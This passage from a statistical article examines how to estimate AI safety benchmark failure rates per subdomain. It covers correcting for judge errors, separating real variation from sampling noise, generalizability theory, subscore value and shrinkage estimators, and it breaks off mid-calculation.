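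At this false alarm rate, *b*, a perfectly safe model would have a measured failure rate of 1.1%. If AILuminate's judges had the same *b*, they would wrongly flag about 11 of a hazard's 1,000 prompts for such a model, and any system would be unlikely to meet the 0.1% threshold for an Excellent grade. The estimate of *b* is also very uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 88. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 6%, and at 6% a true failure rate of 2% would appear as 7.6%.

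Newer judges still miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones when the responses are difficult. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten harmful responses that a smaller judge had confidently passed. Among responses the smaller judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Correcting a rate for judge errors

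Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate *a* and *b* from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that people have also labelled. If it contains *m*_u unsafe and *m*_s safe responses, the corrected rate has a variance of about

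[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*_u + (1 − *p*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*_s] / (1 − *a* − *b*)².

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise, because it divides by a number below 1. If the judge had *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the error rates in one of their examples, the correction would turn a raw rate of 0% in the twelve-subdomain example into −17%, 10% into 0% and 40% into 50%. Evaluators can set the negative values to zero, but the other rates are still more spread out than the raw rates.

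The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error, which combines bias and noise) for this judge at a true failure rate of 15%. Half of the human labels are for safe responses and half for unsafe ones.

| Test items | Human labels | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 13.0 points | 21.1 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |

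With ten items, the correction increases the typical error. Even the much better GPT-4o-mini judge would have a typical error of 12.7 points with the correction and 11.1 without it. The correction helps only when both the test and the calibration set are large, so it suits an overall score better than a subdomain score.

Lee and colleagues also show how to get a more precise estimate from a fixed number of human labels. They start with a small pilot, perhaps ten safe and ten unsafe responses, and then label more of whichever type adds more to the variance. At low failure rates, uncertainty in *b* usually adds the most variance. For the judge in the table, the best split is about 3.7 safe responses for every unsafe one.

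This correction needs *a* and *b* separately, and published agreement figures often don't provide them. For example, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between AIR-Bench's judge and human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa combines the two kinds of error into one number.

An evaluator might save labels by estimating *a* and *b* once and using them everywhere. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut for comparisons between models. Halving 1 − *a* − *b*, known as Youden's J, doubles the standard error of the corrected rate. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model's responses and 0.6 for the other's, using the same correction for both gave a worse comparison than no correction. On real biology questions, the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

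An alternative called PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It takes the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's failure rate on the full test and the judge's failure rate on that sample. It does not divide by J, but it generally needs human labels for every model.

### Judges that behave differently across subdomains

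A shared correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every subdomain. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven automated judges with reference labels on 35,508 responses to Chinese safety questions, and finds that their agreement with the labels varies by risk category and type of request. Among responses to requests for harmful content in acrostic form, the judges detected only 0.7% to 14% of the unsafe ones. This puts *a* above 85%, so the correction would be almost useless for such requests.

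In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 prompts once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the responses with 12 different prompts, all using the same definition of harm. Some prompts asked the judge to assess each response claim by claim, and others asked it to assess the response as a whole. Half gave the judge an expert persona, and each combination came in three wordings. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changing only the wording moved it by up to 20.1 points.

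Most of this variation came from one category:

| HarmBench category | Prompts | Average harmful rate | Range across 12 judge prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
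| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of copyrighted text is harmful. The zero for harassment is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because the models produced hardly anything in that category that could be scored differently under different judge prompts. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge prompt is most accurate. The wording of the judge's instructions matters more than the choice of items in copyright, but elsewhere the ranges are small compared with the 11-point standard deviation of a ten-item subdomain.

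The choice of judge also affects the measured failure rate. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses. The two models agreed on 89% of them, but if anything short of a full refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate is 13% by Llama's labels and 20% by Claude's.

More items can't average out a judge's tendency to be stricter with some models than with others. That takes more judges, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out. But judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the formula for related prompts applies to them too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found their errors so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated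 Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

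## How much the subdomains truly differ

The raw failure rates in the twelve-subdomain example have a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points. With ten items per subdomain, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.3 points even if the model's true failure rate were 15% in every subdomain, so most of the spread could be noise.

Benchmark reports often attribute all of the spread in a model's category scores to the model itself. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, measures how unevenly models behave by the standard deviation of their category scores and by the gap between their best and worst categories. The average gap is 47 points for resistance to jailbreaks and 13.6 points for out-of-distribution inputs, and the paper concludes that safety is "highly fragmented". Safety may well be fragmented, but the gap between best and worst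 also widens when there are fewer items per category or more categories.

### Subtracting the noise

Let *p*_i be the true failure rate in subdomain *i*. Across subdomains, these rates have a mean μ and a variance τ², which is the *between-subdomain variance*. Each raw rate also has its own sampling variance, *p*_i(1 − *p*_i)/*n*. Sampling errors average zero in every subdomain, whatever its true rate, so the two variances add up:

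Var(p̂_i) = τ² + E[*p*_i(1 − *p*_i)]/*n*.

Since E(*p*_i²) = μ² + τ², the expectation on the right equals μ(1 − μ) − τ². Writing *s*² for the observed variance of the raw rates and solving for τ² gives

τ² = [*n s*² − μ(1 − μ)] / (*n* − 1).

Statisticians call this a moment estimate, because it matches the observed mean and variance to their expected values. In the example, the squared deviations from 15% add up to 0.19, and dividing by 11 gives an *s*² of 0.0173. τ² is then (0.173 − 0.1275)/9, or about 0.0050. The estimated standard deviation of the true rates is therefore about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the raw rates.

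The *signal share*, which psychometricians call reliability, is τ² divided by *s*², here about 0.29. It is also the correlation to expect between these twelve raw rates and the twelve from a second test with new items.

More items reduce the sampling variance but leave τ² alone. With τ² fixed at its estimated value, the signal share for *n* items is *n*/(*n* + 24.4), where 24.4 is [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/τ²:

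| Items per subdomain | Standard deviation of the noise | Signal share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 points | 0.29 |
| 18 | 8.2 points | 0.42 |
| 25 | 7.0 points | 0.51 |
| 98 | 3.5 points | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.98 |

The average AIR-Bench category has 18 prompts, and an AILuminate hazard has 1,000. If their failure rates varied as in the example, noise would account for more than half the variance in AIR-Bench and almost none in AILuminate.

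The formula assumes independent items, so it can badly overstate the differences between subdomains when prompts are related. Suppose each subdomain has 18 prompts in six clusters of three, with a correlation of 0.7 within each cluster. Even if every subdomain had a true failure rate of 15%, the formula would give a standard deviation of about 10 points between subdomains, because it treats the extra noise from the clusters as real differences. Evaluators with clustered prompts should subtract the clustered sampling variance instead.

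To check whether subdomains truly differ, one can split each subdomain's items into random halves and correlate the two sets of scores. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, did this 500 times for six small open models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. Within four broad fields, such as the humanities, the average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The models' subject scores had standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, and the high correlations show that most of this spread reflected real differences between subjects. With ten questions per subject instead of the average of about 246, real differences would account for a little under 60% of the variance in subject scores for the model whose scores varied most.

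Splitting a ten-item subdomain in half leaves only five items per half, and the expected correlation between halves in the twelve-subdomain example is only 0.17. When items come in clusters, each cluster has to stay in one half. Otherwise, the shared wording will raise the correlation.

### Testing whether the rates are equal

A homogeneity test asks how often equal true rates would produce a spread at least as large as the one observed. Its statistic adds up the squared deviations of the raw rates from the overall rate p̄ and divides them by the sampling variance under equality:

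*X*² = Σ *n*(p̂_i − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

In the example, *X*² is 10 × 0.19/0.1275, or 14.9. If the twelve true rates were equal, *X*² would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 11 and reaches 14.9 about 19% of the time. The test does not reject equality at the usual 5% level. The chi-square approximation is rough when the expected number of failures per subdomain is only 1.5. An evaluator can avoid the approximation by shuffling the 18 failures at random among the 120 items many times and counting how often *X*² reaches 14.9.

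This result doesn't prove that the rates are equal. Suppose the true rates follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7 points. The middle 80% of them would run from about 7% to 25%, a difference that matters for deployment. With ten items per subdomain, the test would reject equality only about one time in five. Raising its power to four times in five would take nearly 50 items per subdomain.

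The estimate of τ² is just as uncertain. It is negative whenever *X*² is below 11, which happens in more than half of tests when the rates are equal and in about 30% when their standard deviation is 7 points. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, and a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that the model is equally safe in every subdomain.

If the true rates follow a Beta distribution, a 95% interval for their standard deviation in the example runs from 0 to roughly 18 points. At 18 points, ten items would give a signal share of 0.77, and 12 would give 0.8. At 0, the subdomains would all have the same true rate, so the signal share would be 0 however many items were used. The estimate that a signal share of 0.8 takes 98 items is therefore a rough planning number. The same uncertainty affects any method that uses τ² to adjust the raw rates.

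Adding items to each subdomain solves only part of the problem, because the precision of the estimated variance between subdomains also depends on how many subdomains there are. Even if an evaluator knew twelve normally distributed true rates exactly, the variance calculated from them would have a standard error of about 43% of its value. The standard error would be about 82% with four subdomains and 8% with the 314 in AIR-Bench. Lin and colleagues accordingly estimate how much subjects differ within each of MMLU's four fields, but do not try to estimate from those four how much fields differ in general.

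### Subdomains that are hard for every model

A high failure rate in one subdomain can mean that the model has an unusual weakness there, or that the subdomain is hard for all models. These invented true failure rates contain both cases:

| Subdomain | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Privacy | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Credit decisions | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
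| Average | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% |

Model B fails on 25% of credit requests, its worst result by far, but the average model also fails on 25% of them. Model A's 15% failure rate on privacy is lower, but it is 10 points higher than expected. A is 5 points safer than average overall, and privacy is 5 points easier than average, so A's expected rate there is 5%. The 10-point excess is a weakness specific to A, which statisticians call an interaction between model and subdomain. It equals the model's rate in the subdomain, minus the model's average, minus the subdomain's average, plus the overall average.

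Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this arithmetic to variances. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, explains that an evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, meaning whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart. The other conditions that could have been different, such as the items or the judge, are called facets. For models tested on the same items within subdomains, the score of model *m* on item *i* of subdomain *d* is

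*X*_mdi = μ + model_m + subdomain_d + (model × subdomain)_md + item_i + residual_mdi.

Each term after μ has its own variance. The model variance measures how much models differ in overall safety, and the subdomain variance how much subdomains differ in difficulty. The interaction variance measures how much models differ in which subdomains they are weak in. The item variance comes from prompts that are easier or harder for every model. The residual combines each model's particular reactions to an item with chance variation between runs, and only repeated runs can separate the two.

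The τ² from a single model is the sum of the subdomain variance and the interaction variance, so the twelve-subdomain example can't show which is larger. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator asking whether a model gives dangerous advice, but it does matter to a developer. A weakness found only in the developer's model suggests a gap in its training, while one that all models share could also come from unusually hard prompts or a strict judge. Testing more models on the same ten prompts wouldn't reveal the cause of a shared weakness, because any unusually hard prompts would affect all of them.

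The choice of object also determines which variances count as error. A judge's strictness and the difficulty of the items affect an estimated failure rate even when they affect all models equally, but only interactions with the model can change a ranking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in safety labels on AILuminate, and differences between items within a hazard category made up 20.8%.

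### Five models on four safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied generalizability theory to four safety tests that are in effect very broad subdomains: social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, programs that break up a task or have the model check its work. The study has 60,112 scored responses.

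When answering directly, models avoided sycophancy in only 11% to 49% of responses, depending on the model. Differences between benchmarks explained 15.1% of the variance in single responses, and the interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9%. Most of the rest was variation between responses under the same conditions.

The interaction looks much larger in the average rates than in the single responses. Each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold has about 650 responses, so averaging removes most of the noise, and Gringras attributes 58.8% of the random variance in these rates to the interaction. That percentage must leave out the average difference between benchmarks, because that difference was eight times as large as the interaction in the single responses. It still implies that a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark.

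Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in the models' overall scores that reflects real differences between models. It was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. One of the six models had no usable sycophancy results, so the calculation covers only five. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, while a method that could use all six models gave 0.37. The interval reached zero in both cases. Doubling the scaffolds to eight and tripling the benchmarks to twelve would raise the projected coefficient to only 0.51.

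Gringras concludes that these data don't support using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model. That is sound, but the data don't show that composite scores are useless either, because a coefficient of 0.88 would be very good. The 58.8% is also a rough estimate because it comes from five models and four benchmarks, and having tens of thousands of responses doesn't make up for that. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about its own analysis, where the error variance has tens of thousands of degrees of freedom but the variance between systems has only one fewer than the number of systems.

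### When more items stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much longer tests could improve the rankings of AI agents. Their main data set has 29,923 attempts at tasks such as programming and web browsing, from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. These are tests of ability, but the mathematics is the same for safety. With *n*_i tasks and *n*_a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

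σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n*_i + σ²_MA/*n*_a + σ²_res/(*n*_i *n*_a)].

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_IM the interaction of model and task, σ²_MA the interaction of model and scaffold, and σ²_res the residual. As the number of tasks grows, the terms containing *n*_i shrink toward zero, but σ²_MA/*n*_a remains. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and some models did much better with one than with another.

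Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10 on each of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability was much higher, 0.935 to 0.994, when the same benchmarks were used to rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold, because an advantage from a particular scaffold is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

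Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, raised the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, whereas the full set costs more than $47,000. The model estimates from the pooled analysis also matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than plain average scores did, although three of those comparisons had only six or seven models.

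The same reasoning applies to safety subdomains. If an evaluator divides *N* items equally among *D* subdomains, the error variance in comparing models' overall scores is mainly the interaction variance divided by *D* plus the residual variance divided by *N*. Adding subdomains with *N* fixed reduces the first term without increasing the second. A benchmark with 314 small categories is therefore well designed for comparing models overall but badly designed for measuring any one category, because each category's score depends on only 18 prompts.

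### When a subdomain score beats the overall score

Exam boards have a similar problem with subscores, the marks for parts of a test such as algebra or geometry. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding which to report. A subscore has added value if the observed subscore predicts the examinee's true subscore better than the total score does. Both predictions start from the average subscore and adjust it, one using the examinee's observed subscore and the other using the total score.

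The comparison uses the share of the squared error that each prediction removes, relative to giving everyone the average. For the subscore, this share equals its signal share across examinees, *r*_s. For the total, it is the total's signal share, *r*_x, times the squared correlation ρ² between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore therefore has added value when

*r*_s > ρ² *r*_x.

For a safety benchmark, the examinees are models and the subscores are subdomain rates. *r*_s measures how well one subdomain separates different models, so it can differ from the signal share of one model's twelve rates. With an *r*_s of 0.29 for a subdomain and an *r*_x of 0.9 for the total, the subdomain score would add value only if ρ were below 0.57. At a higher ρ, the overall failure rate would be a better guide to how a model behaves in that subdomain.

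*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a test for teachers with four 30-item sections. The sections' signal shares were 0.71, 0.85, 0.67 and 0.72, and the total score's values as a predictor of the same sections were 0.72, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.79. Only the second section, mathematics, passed, because its signal share was higher than the total's value.

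They also built three matching forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science items, using the answers of several thousand examinees. Of the 6,035 who scored in the bottom quarter in science on the first form, 34% scored above the bottom quarter on the second and 49% on the third. Science scores on the first form correlated 0.42 with science scores on the second and 0.50 with total scores on the second. The total score therefore predicted an examinee's science score on another form better than the science score did.

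Most educational subscores fail the criterion. Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 tests in use, of which 16 had no subscore with added value. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for noise. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, fitted a formula to a large simulation so that test designers can check this in advance:

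value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51*r*_s − 0.67*c*,

where *c* is the noise-corrected correlation between the subscore and the rest of the test. A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. The formula agreed with the full calculation for all twelve subscores of two professional exams.

Safety subdomains might do better than this record suggests. Many exams measure a single ability, whereas Stewart and colleagues found three separate factors behind refusals on HarmBench. More detailed scoring may also help. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) found that subscores add value more often when items allow partial credit, as AIR-Bench does with its middle grade.

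Applying the criterion requires results from many models, and estimates from a few dozen would be rough. Models from the same developer are also less independent than exam candidates, which makes the estimates rougher. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the method relies on sample estimates without accounting for their sampling error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how standard statistical tests can check whether a subscore really meets the criterion.

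The criterion also ignores how hard a subdomain is for all models. If every model failed 20 points more often on credit decisions, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the criterion's result. *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores* (Jiang and Raymond, 2018) studied an index from Robert Brennan that does count such differences. The index estimates the signal share of the whole set of subscores, and it averaged 0.63 across 108 simulated conditions. In many of those conditions, Haberman's criterion favored reporting the subscores even though the index was only between 0.5 and 0.8. However, the index treats the observed average difficulty of each subtest as its true difficulty. With ten items per subdomain, it would count some differences as real that come only from the choice of prompts.

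## Shrinking raw rates toward a common mean

With a signal share of 0.29, only about 29% of a raw rate's distance from the average is likely to reflect a true difference. *Shrinkage* moves each raw rate toward a more stable value, and further when the rate is based on fewer items. The simplest stable value to use is the average over all subdomains.

### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, James and Stein (1961) studied how to estimate several unknown values from one noisy measurement of each. They assumed independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance σ², and judged the estimates by their total squared error. With at least three values, their method of pulling every measurement toward a target chosen in advance gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements unchanged, whatever the true values are.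 If all *k* true values equal the target, the expected total falls from *k*σ² to 2σ². The gain shrinks as the true values move away from the target.

A more practical version uses the observed average x̄ as the target and needs at least four values:

estimate_i = x̄ + [1 − (*k* − 3)σ²/*S*] × (*x*_i − x̄),

where *S* is the sum of squared deviations from x̄. It works because noise makes measurements more spread out than the true values. The highest ones tend to be too high and the lowest too low, so pulling them all inward usually removes more error than it adds.

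In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried this version on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it, after transforming the averages so that all had about the same variance. The formula moved each transformed average 79% of the way to the mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunk estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom Efron and Morris included as a hard case. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, his shrunk estimate was .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

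The theorem doesn't apply exactly to safety scores, because counts out of ten are far from normal and their variance depends on the failure rate. James and Stein state without proof that normality isn't essential, but they don't recommend a formula for non-normal data. Their formula for normal data, with σ² = 0.01275 and *S* = 0.19 from the twelve-subdomain example, would keep 40% of each subdomain's deviation from the mean and turn 4 failures out of 10 into an estimate of 25%.

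### The beta-binomial estimator

One method for count data assumes that the true failure rates follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution across subdomains. With *M* = *a* + *b*, the distribution has mean μ = *a*/*M* and variance μ(1 − μ)/(*M* + 1), so a large *M* means that the subdomains have similar failure rates.

The evaluator fits this prior to all the subdomains together. Its mean is the overall failure rate, 15%. Its variance is the between-subdomain variance already estimated, about 0.0050, which gives an *M* of about 24.4, the same as in the signal-share formula. So *a* is about 3.7 and *b* is about 20.7.

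The next step is to update the prior with one subdomain's results. The chance of *x* failures in *n* items is proportional to *p*^*x*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*), and the prior is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). Multiplying them adds the exponents, which gives another Beta distribution:

Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*).

Its mean is (*a* + *x*)/(*M* + *n*), which is a weighted average of the raw rate and the overall rate:

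shrunk rate = [*n*/(*n* + *M*)] × *x*/*n* + [*M*/(*n* + *M*)] × μ.

Shrinking the raw rates has the same effect as adding 24.4 imaginary items with a 15% failure rate to every subdomain. The raw rate gets a weight of 10/34.4, or 0.29, which is the signal share.

| Failures out of 10 | Raw rate | Shrunk rate | 95% interval if the prior is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 3% to 23% |
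| 1 | 10% | 14% | 4% to 27% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 6% to 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% | 8% to 34% |
| 4 | 40% | 22% | 10% to 37% |

Adding items quickly reduces the shrinkage. With the same prior and 40 failures in 100 items, the raw rate of 40% would have a weight of 0.80, and the shrunk rate would be 35%.

If the prior is right, the typical error across subdomains falls from 11.1 points to 6.0. The James-Stein formula shrinks the rates less because its *k* − 3 factor partly allows for the spread being estimated from only twelve subdomains.

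Some software uses the normal formula with a separate estimated variance for each subdomain. As with the normal interval, that variance is zero when a subdomain has no observed failures, so the formula leaves the raw rate at 0%. The beta-binomial method avoids this problem because its weight depends only on *n* and *M*.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested shrinkage on language models. They drew small samples from large question sets 1,000 times, estimated four models' accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full sets. On multiple-choice questions, shrinkage reduced squared error by an average of about 30% compared with the raw scores. They shrank the scores toward a regression prediction, but each model's predictions hardly varied between topics, so in practice each score moved toward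 its model's average. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics have many questions, shrinkage did slightly worse than the raw scores. The experiment measured accuracy in small models, so it doesn't show how well the method works when failures are rare.

Medical researchers use similar methods when they ask whether a drug works equally well across 10 to 30 patient groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance has proposed shrinkage for this purpose, and that evidence from identical late-stage trials suggests it can predict better than standard estimates.

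### Uncertainty in the prior

The intervals in the table come from plug-in empirical Bayes, which estimates μ and *M* from the data and then treats them as known. With only twelve subdomains, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true rates ran from 0 to about 18 percentage points. For a subdomain with 4 failures out of 10, the estimated rate would be 15% if the standard deviation were 0 and 34% if it were 18 points.

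A full Bayesian fit gives μ and *M* their own priors and averages over all the values that could have produced the data. The variance of a true rate *p* then has two parts:

Var(*p*) = E[Var(*p* | μ, *M*)] + Var(E[*p* | μ, *M*]).

The plug-in method leaves out the second part, so its intervals are too narrow. Suppose an evaluator keeps μ at 15%, treats all standard deviations from 0 to about 20 points as equally likely beforehand, and weights each by how well it fits the twelve counts. The estimate for the worst subdomain stays at 22%, but its standard deviation rises from 7.0 to 9.1 points, and the upper end of its interval rises from 37% to about 45%. Letting μ vary too would widen the interval further.

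The plug-in method fails completely when the estimated between-subdomain variance is zero or negative, as it often is in tests this small. *M* is then infinite, so every subdomain gets the same failure rate with a zero-width interval. A full Bayesian fit would still allow the rates to differ.

Estimating the prior adds less error as the number of subdomains grows. For normal data with a signal share of 0.29, shrinkage with a known prior would leave 29% of the raw squared error. The James-Stein formula would leave about 47% with twelve subdomains and 30% with the 314 in AIR-Bench. An evaluator with hundreds of subdomains can therefore use the plug-in method with little loss, but one with a dozen should fit the full model.

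Fogliato and colleagues' results also suggest some caution about intervals. Their shrinkage intervals were 20% narrower than those for the raw scores. Most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, but their stated confidence was 95%.

AI evaluators have started to use full Bayesian models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a model that shrinks the scores of thinly tested items toward the average of all items. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on five laboratory tasks. Some of its statistical models treated the tasks separately, and others shared information between them. The researchers used cross-validation to choose among the models that followed individual participants, and the one they selected shared information between tasks.

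### Why safety evaluators may object

Lowering total error is of little use if the method hides the one subdomain where a model is dangerous. The table shows how the beta-binomial estimator performs at different true failure rates, with ten items and the same prior as in the example.

| True failure rate | Typical error of the raw rate | Average shrunk rate | Typical error of the shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
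| 2% | 4.4 points | 11% | 9.3 points |
| 5% | 6.9 points | 12% | 7.4 points |
| 15% | 11.3 points | 15% | 3.3 points |
| 30% | 14.5 points | 19% | 11.4 points |
| 40% | 15.5 points | 22% | 18.3 points |
| 60% | 15.5 points | 28% | 32.2 points |

If a model helps with 60% of requests in a subdomain, its shrunken estimate would average 28%. The raw rate would be noisy but would average 60%.

Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of empirical Bayes methods in economics, give an exact boundary for this effect. Shrinkage increases the expected squared error of any value whose distance from the mean is more than

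√(2 + σ²/τ²)

standard deviations of the true values. In the example, that is 2.1 standard deviations, or about 15 points, so a subdomain with a true failure rate above 30% would do worse. Their formula uses one sampling variance, whereas the variance of a failure rate grows as the rate approaches 50%. A direct binomial calculation finds that shrinkage helps between about 5% and 35% and does harm outside that range. If the fitted prior is right, only about 1% of subdomains have true rates above 35%, but a prior fitted to twelve small counts is poor evidence about how common dangerous subdomains are.

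Shrinking every subdomain toward the same mean also assumes that the subdomains are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. Their true rates may still differ. Developers often train models hardest against the most severe harms, so exchangeability is doubtful for many safety benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rates of unsafe responses without any attack were 1.56% for violent crimes, 3.65% for indiscriminate weapons and 5.21% for child sexual exploitation, but 17.71% for hate and 20.31% for sexual content.

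A subdomain with a true rate of 1.56% has an 85% chance of no failures in ten items. Shrinking that result toward 15% would give an estimate of 11%, seven times the true rate. James and Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across all the values, even if they are unrelated, but not to the error in each one.

Unequal numbers of items raise a further problem, because rates shrink the most in the subdomains with the fewest items. In Efron and Morris's analysis of infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, the city with the highest raw rate had a very small sample and fell to twelfth place after shrinkage. That is sensible if its high rate was mostly noise. But if evaluators find it hardest to write items for the most dangerous subdomains, the method will most strongly shrink the rates it should leave alone. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage still reduces average error by a predictable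 amount if extreme values don't tend to have larger standard errors.

They found that this condition failed for middle schools in a North Carolina district, where schools with noisier estimates tended to have worse results. They therefore let the prior's mean and variance depend on the standard error. An evaluator could similarly let them depend on the number of items, given enough subdomains to estimate the relationship.

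When every subdomain has the same number of items, shrinkage never changes their order. The subdomain with 4 failures is still the worst of the twelve at 22%. The danger is that someone compares that 22% with a limit of, say, 30% and decides the model is safe enough.

### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris responded with a limited-translation estimator, which shrinks as usual but caps how far any estimate can move. With full shrinkage, the expected squared error for a single baseball player could be as high as 4.60 times that of his raw average. A cap that kept 80% of the expected reduction in error lowered that maximum to 1.52 times. With the cap, Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, close to his actual .346.

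The cap made the estimate worse for another player, Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage predicted .244, but the cap held his estimate down at .218. Total squared error also rose, from 5.01 to about 5.8. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extended the method to several measurements per subject. They found the same trade-off, with the expected error for an extreme subject leveling off instead of growing without limit, but slightly higher error on average.

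In the twelve-subdomain example, a normal approximation puts the 80% cap at about 8 points, so the estimate for a subdomain with 4 failures out of 10 would be 32% instead of 22%. The cap applies equally to lucky or unlucky draws and real outliers. Even if all the true rates were 15%, the worst subdomain would get an estimate of at least 32% in nearly half of such tests.

### Priors that expect outliers

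A Beta prior fitted to the example gives very high failure rates almost no probability, so the method treats them as noise. A heavy-tailed prior gives them more probability. One such prior is a mixture in which 95% of subdomains follow the fitted Beta distribution and 5% are outliers whose true rates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The ordinary prior gives a 5.4% chance of exactly 4 failures in ten items, while the outlier prior gives 1/11, or 9.1%. After 4 failures, the probability that the subdomain is an outlier is therefore

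0.05 × 0.091 / (0.05 × 0.091 + 0.95 × 0.054) = 0.08.

An ordinary subdomain with this result has an estimate of 22%, and an outlier has an estimate of 42%. Weighting them by 0.92 and 0.08 gives 24%. Repeating the calculation for worse results shows where the mixture begins to matter:

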